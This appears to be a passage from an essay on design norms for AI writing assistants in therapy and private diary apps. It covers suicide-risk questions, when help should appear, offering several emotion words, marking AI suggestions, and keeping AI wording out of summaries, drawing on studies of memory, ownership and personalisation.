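Studies suggest that this question doesn't plant the idea of suicide, though people sometimes worry that it could. Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly chose which of 2,342 high school students in New York State answered questions about suicide in a first survey. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking about suicide led to a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. The questions in this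 research came from people or questionnaires, not chatbots, but the evidence is still better than for any of the norms above.

A direct question also leaves the client as the authority on her feelings. It introduces a subject she hasn't mentioned, but unlike "You feel hopeless", it makes no claim about her.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it has made the need to notice indirect signals of self-harm more explicit in its Model Spec. Askell and colleagues want Claude to always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the company deploying it has instructed otherwise. But the National Academy of Medicine warns that chatbots do not consistently identify crises or connect people with suitable help, so a therapist shouldn't rely on an app to catch a crisis.

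If the client answers yes, the assistant should stop exploring her feelings and help her reach a person: a crisis line, emergency services if she may act soon, and the therapist if they have agreed on this beforehand. If she answers no, the assistant should believe her enough to continue, but keep her original sentence in the record because she may have been afraid of what would happen if she said yes.

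The same applies to danger from other people. A woman who writes that her boyfriend "gets a bit intense" when she goes out may be describing a sulk or an assault. The assistant should ask whether he has ever hurt or threatened her, rather than how his intensity makes her feel.

Rewriting is especially risky in therapeutic settings because models tend to replace strong words with milder ones. If an app changes "I want to disappear" to "I feel overwhelmed and need some space", the new sentence may read well and comfort the client, but her therapist will not see the words that should have prompted a phone call.

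## How an assistant should help with a diary

A therapist who reads "guilt about boundaries" in a client's notes can ask the client about it at the next session. Usually no professional reads the entries in a diary app, so nobody notices if a user accepted the suggested word "guilty" only because she was tired.

A diary also has no outside reader. An assistant has good reason to clarify vague wording in an email, because it can confuse the recipient. But a diarist who writes "I've felt off since Mum's call" already knows how her evening went, so the vague wording won't confuse her.

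A year later, the writer will rely on her diary entry for much of what she remembers. She may not know whether an emotion word in it is wrong, and a wrong one will be harder to correct than it was the next morning. Details such as what her mother said and how long the silence lasted will help her more than a polished sentence.

The norms for therapy still apply where they fit, including asking a direct question when a writer may be in danger. The developer of a diary assistant also has at least seven choices to make.

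| Design choice | Norm | Support |
|---|---|---|
| When help appears | After a first draft, or when the writer asks | Tested with ideas for essays |
| What comes first | A question about the event, before any emotion word | Tested in gratitude writing, with mixed results |
| How many options | Several that differ in meaning, plus "none of these" | Number tested in short stories and arguments; the rest inferred |
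| How certain it sounds | Tentative, and never more certain than the writer | Ethical argument alone |
| What the app keeps | The first draft, with the assistant's contributions marked | Inferred from an experiment on memory |
| What later summaries use | The writer's own wording, and AI wording only if she has since confirmed it | Inferred from experiments on memory and learned bias |
| Whose style it uses | Its own, unless the writer asks for hers | Inferred from two experiments on personalisation |

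"Tested" means an experiment varied the feature and measured some effect on writers, but none measured whether people understood their feelings better. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from experiments on a related question.

### Waiting for a first draft

A completion that appears within a second or two easily interrupts a person who is still looking for the right word. One writer in *Reactive Writers* typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing. A diary assistant should give the writer time to work out what she thinks before it shows any suggestions.

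*Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who used a language model from the start with people who listed their own ideas before using it. The sixty participants came up with ideas to support claims, for example that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain health conditions. Those who began alone felt more autonomous (4.40 against 3.42 on a seven-point scale) and had a stronger sense of ownership (4.99 against 3.97). Their final ideas also overlapped less with the model's. Part of the difference in overlap comes from the study's design, because people can't copy an idea they haven't seen yet.

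Confidence in their own creativity also fell among people who used the model immediately, from 5.09 before the task to 4.63 afterwards, but hardly changed among those who started alone. Those who started alone took about 12 minutes on average, compared with under 10 for the others. The task was to list reasons why sleepiness is unhealthy, which is very different from writing about one's mother, so the size of these effects may not carry over to diaries.

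Letting the writer decide when to ask for help has less direct support. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends it, but its assistant waited for a request in every task that involved AI, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of waiting. The assistant offered only one sentence at a time, in grey, and people still felt less ownership of their text than when they wrote without it. Waiting for a request is probably not enough on its own to preserve that sense of ownership.

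Many writers want to control when an assistant helps them. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) lists on/off switches for AI assistance among the features that help writers keep their autonomy. In the gratitude experiment by Bui and colleagues, one participant wished the help would stay hidden "until I knew I needed it".

Waiting to offer help is mainly a problem for people who can't write a first sentence. They should be able to ask the assistant for a question when the page is empty, since questions helped the actors in Kang and colleagues' study start writing sooner.

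### Asking about the event first

A question such as "What happened on the call?" lets the writer collect evidence before she interprets it, whereas a suggested emotion word gives her an interpretation to collect evidence for. Even a single word can have this effect. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes earlier research in which people shown single-word suggestions used those words instead of coming up with their own.

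In the gratitude experiment, people felt more ownership of their private reflections when the assistant asked questions, but their mood improved more when it offered completions. A developer who cares mainly about how users feel after 15 minutes could reasonably choose completions. The case for questions depends on the diary's other purpose, helping the writer work out what she feels.

Questions can steer a writer too. "What made you feel guilty?" assumes guilt, as the suggested sentence does, while "What did your mother do wrong?" assumes that she was at fault. In *Reactive Writers*, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on that topic in the text people typed themselves. Questions may well have a similar influence. The assistant should therefore ask about something the writer has already mentioned, and only one thing at a time.

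The assistant also shouldn't ask the same thing again in different words. One participant in the gratitude experiment complained that new tips were sometimes old ones reworded, and another wanted the assistant never to repeat a suggestion they had rejected.

### Several meanings, and a way out

As in therapy, the assistant should name several different feelings, so that the writer doesn't search her memory only for signs of guilt.

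*Choice Over Control* (2023) compared showing people one suggestion at a time with showing them three as they wrote short stories and arguments. People felt less in control with one suggestion and found the help more distracting and less useful. Of those who stated a preference, 75 wanted several suggestions and 23 wanted one. A participant who liked both said that with a single suggestion "I might just have settled for the first one". The single suggestion appeared inside the text and the three appeared in a list, so the layout may explain some of the difference.

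But people also accepted suggestions more often when they had three to choose from. A longer list is more likely to include something that fits, and it also makes the assistant's words more likely to end up in the diary. Three options are better than one only if they suggest different interpretations. "Guilty", "ashamed" and "remorseful" would make the woman feel she had a choice while steering her towards the same conclusion as "guilty" alone.

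Including "None of these" avoids implying that the answer must be on the list, which matters because people often find such lists restrictive. "Not sure yet" also makes the list less restrictive by letting her leave the question open without abandoning the entry. However, reading a list takes time. In *Choice Over Control*, people who wrote with three suggestions took longer than people who wrote with none.

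### Sounding no surer than the writer

Fluent prose can make an assistant seem better informed than it is. One participant in *Reactive Writers* thought the suggestions sounded as if someone had researched the topic, and "kinda started believing in it". The wording "I felt guilty" sounds certain, but the woman isn't sure she felt that way, and her assistant has only six words to work from.

To be honest, an assistant should suggest wording for a diarist's feelings tentatively, as a therapist should, even if this does little to protect her from being influenced. It should also keep the doubts she expresses. If she writes "maybe a bit guilty" and the assistant changes it to "guilty", the entry misrepresents how sure she was that evening.

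An assistant can also hedge too much. If a user writes "I'm furious", the assistant shouldn't turn this into "you may be feeling some anger". A constant "perhaps" becomes tiresome, and users may stop noticing it.

### Keeping the draft and marking the assistant's part

The best evidence for marking comes from an experiment on how well people remember where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant produced 40 ideas, half with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences and said whether they had come up with each idea and written each sentence alone or with AI.

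| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They identified the source correctly 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

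A feeling about one's mother is more memorable than an idea about plastic waste, and 40 ideas in one session are easy to mix up. But a diary writer may reread an entry after years rather than a week. She will probably sometimes mistake an assistant's interpretation for her own, especially if she reworded it.

An app that highlights only inserted text would miss suggestions that influence what a writer types herself. If she sees the word "guilty" and then types "I keep feeling bad about saying no", she chose every word, but the idea came from the suggestion. The app should therefore keep her first draft and a list of the suggestions she saw before continuing, as well as marking the words she accepted. In *Who Owns the Text?*, suggestions were grey while people considered them and turned black once accepted. This helps a writer while she is deciding, but she can't see which words were suggested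 when she rereads the text. The paper suggests that future tools use permanent marks.

If diary writers have to retype or rework suggestions, they could feel more ownership of them but remember less well where they came from. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier research in which people felt more ownership of suggestions they had worked into the text by hand than of suggestions the software inserted. The results from Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea becomes harder to trace once people have put it into their own words.

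Marks that show AI-suggested wording clutter a diary page, and a stored history of suggestions keeps words the writer may have rejected for good reason. The marks should be faint, and the history should stay hidden until the writer opens it. Because the diary is hers, she should also be able to delete both.

### Keeping AI wording out of later summaries

Many people will look back on their diaries through a summary or a mood chart instead of rereading the entries. Suppose the woman writes 20 vague entries in a year. On her own, she would have called the feeling guilt in four of them, and she accepts "guilty" from the assistant in six more. A summary that counts every entry will show guilt in half of them, while one that counts only her own wording will show it in a fifth.

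The error can also reinforce itself. An assistant that reads the diary to learn about its user will find guilt in ten entries, including the six where it suggested the word, and so has more reason to suggest guilt again. After seeing the word often enough, she may begin to name guilt unprompted, much as the participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment picked up an AI system's bias in judging faces.

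She may also not notice if a summary goes beyond what she wrote. Zindulka and colleagues mixed solutions that participants had never seen with ones they had. When an unseen solution was for a problem they had worked on, participants claimed to remember working on that solution about 39% of the time. If a summary added a plausible sentence about her mother, she could easily mistake it for something she once wrote.

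Summaries should therefore quote the writer, with dates, and leave out emotion words that came from the assistant. She can restore one of those words by confirming it later, preferably after describing the event again without looking at the entry. This will make summaries less tidy, and some will miss a pattern that the assistant had correctly identified.

### Why the assistant shouldn't imitate her

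People often use the style of a sentence as a clue to who wrote it. If the assistant writes the way the woman does, she loses this clue both when she decides whether to accept a sentence and when she rereads it.

Experiments have found opposite effects of personalisation on people's sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, people regained some of that sense and accepted more AI text when the assistant imitated their style. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 participants read two newspaper articles with opposing views and write an argumentative essay with an AI assistant. The group whose assistant based its suggestions only on the passages each person had highlighted felt less ownership than the group whose assistant used the full articles.

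| Average result | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Edits | 588 | 1,847 |

People in the personalised group highlighted 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the other group. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" rather than understanding the articles. A simpler explanation may also play a part. The highlights had already narrowed the material to what each person wanted to use, so the suggestions may have needed less editing.

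The two experiments don't contradict each other, because one personalised the style and the other the content. In both, people took more text from the personalised assistant. In a diary, that is a reason for caution even when people feel more ownership of the text, since a sentence in a familiar style can still be false. Given the second result, people who know their assistant learns from their entries might also begin to write for it, for instance by recording the moods it responds to. Neither experiment involved diaries, and essays that consist mostly of AI text are a poor model for them.

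An assistant with its own plain style will sometimes suggest phrases the writer would never use, which she can reword. Someone who writes with difficulty, for example because of a disability, may prefer suggestions in her own style and should be able to turn this on, with the marks left in place.

### Why a warning label isn't enough

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" may not be an adequate substitute for this work. Science News reports that a similar one failed to protect people in the opinion experiments.

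A general warning does little to help the writer, because she still doesn't know whether "guilty" is wrong or which word would be better. By the time she thinks about the warning, she has already read the suggestion, which may be enough to influence her.

The app should still tell her that the assistant guesses from what people often write, because she has a right to know where its suggestions come from. The other norms change what she sees and when she sees it. Even the marks show her more than a label does, because they identify particular words that she can compare with her draft. We don't know whether people would make that comparison, and marks could be as easy to ignore as disclaimers.

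### Three objections from users

People who wrote private reflections for Bui and colleagues rated sentence completions about seven points higher than questions on a 100-point usability scale. Ease of use matters because a diary can't help people who find it tedious and give it up. But usability scales only measure how easy a system is to use, and the easiest way to fill a diary is to let the software write it. The questions also took longer to appear, were off to the side and failed to load more often, so better software could close some of the gap. An assistant can also make writing easier without interpreting anything, by correcting spelling or finishing a half-typed word.

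Questions are also easy to overlook. Of the 199 people who could receive them, only 110 rated even one, though others may have read them without rating them. Some didn't need them. One participant said that "the words flowed without anything else needed". For the rest, a button beside the text would be easier to find than a panel that changes by itself. The app could also attach each question to the relevant sentence. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that anchoring AI comments to the text improved writers' sense of agency and ownership.

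The third and most serious objection is that asking only open questions is little help to people with alexithymia, and sometimes to people writing in a second language.

The assistant should offer emotion words outright when the writer asks for them, either in the entry itself or through a setting she chose beforehand. A pause or a vague word like "off" does not count as a request. The main reason for this rule is the writer's authority over her own diary, which gives her the right to ask for help as well as to be left alone.

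The assistant should begin by suggesting single words, so that the writer still composes the sentence herself. Each word should come with something she can check, such as "guilty: you'd want to apologise" or "worried: you'd want to ring and see if she's all right". Someone with alexithymia may find it easier to say what he wanted to do than what he felt. If a writer asks for a full sentence, the assistant should show her one beside her draft, or preferably two with different meanings, because refusing would overrule her about her own diary.

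### The Sunday entry again

The woman types "I've felt off since Mum's call" and stops. Under these norms, the assistant suggests nothing while she pauses. Forty seconds later, she adds, "She went quiet when I said I couldn't come at the weekend."

She still feels something is missing, so she taps a button to get a question. The assistant asks, "What do you keep going back to?" It doesn't mention guilt or boundaries. She types, "The quiet. I nearly rang her back."

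Now she wants a word for it and taps another button. The app lists "guilty", "hurt", "angry" and "worried", with a short clue for each. Below them are "none of these" and "not sure yet". She looks at "guilty" for a while, thinks about why she nearly rang, and writes, "Maybe a bit guilty, but mostly I wanted her to say it was fine."

The assistant does not offer to improve the sentence. It puts a faint mark under "guilty" and stores the list she saw.

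Because she has turned on follow-ups, the app prompts her a week later to write how she now sees the call, without showing her Sunday's entry. She writes that she is annoyed because her mother had known for a month that she was working that weekend. The app adds this under the new date and leaves Sunday's text unchanged. Keeping both entries leaves open whether she felt guilty on Sunday and annoyed a week later, or was annoyed all along.

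| | Accepting the rewrite | Under these norms |
|---|---|---|
| The entry | "I felt guilty for setting a boundary with my mother." | Her own sentences about the call, the silence and what she wanted |
| The stored record | The final sentence | Her first draft, the question, the four words she saw, and the source of "guilty" |
| The mood chart | Guilt | "Off", in her word |
| A summary in December | "You often felt guilty about setting boundaries." | Her lines from both dates, in quotation marks |

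The second version took her several minutes longer, and on many evenings she won't want to spend that time. On those evenings, she should be able to write "off", close the app and find the word unchanged the next day.
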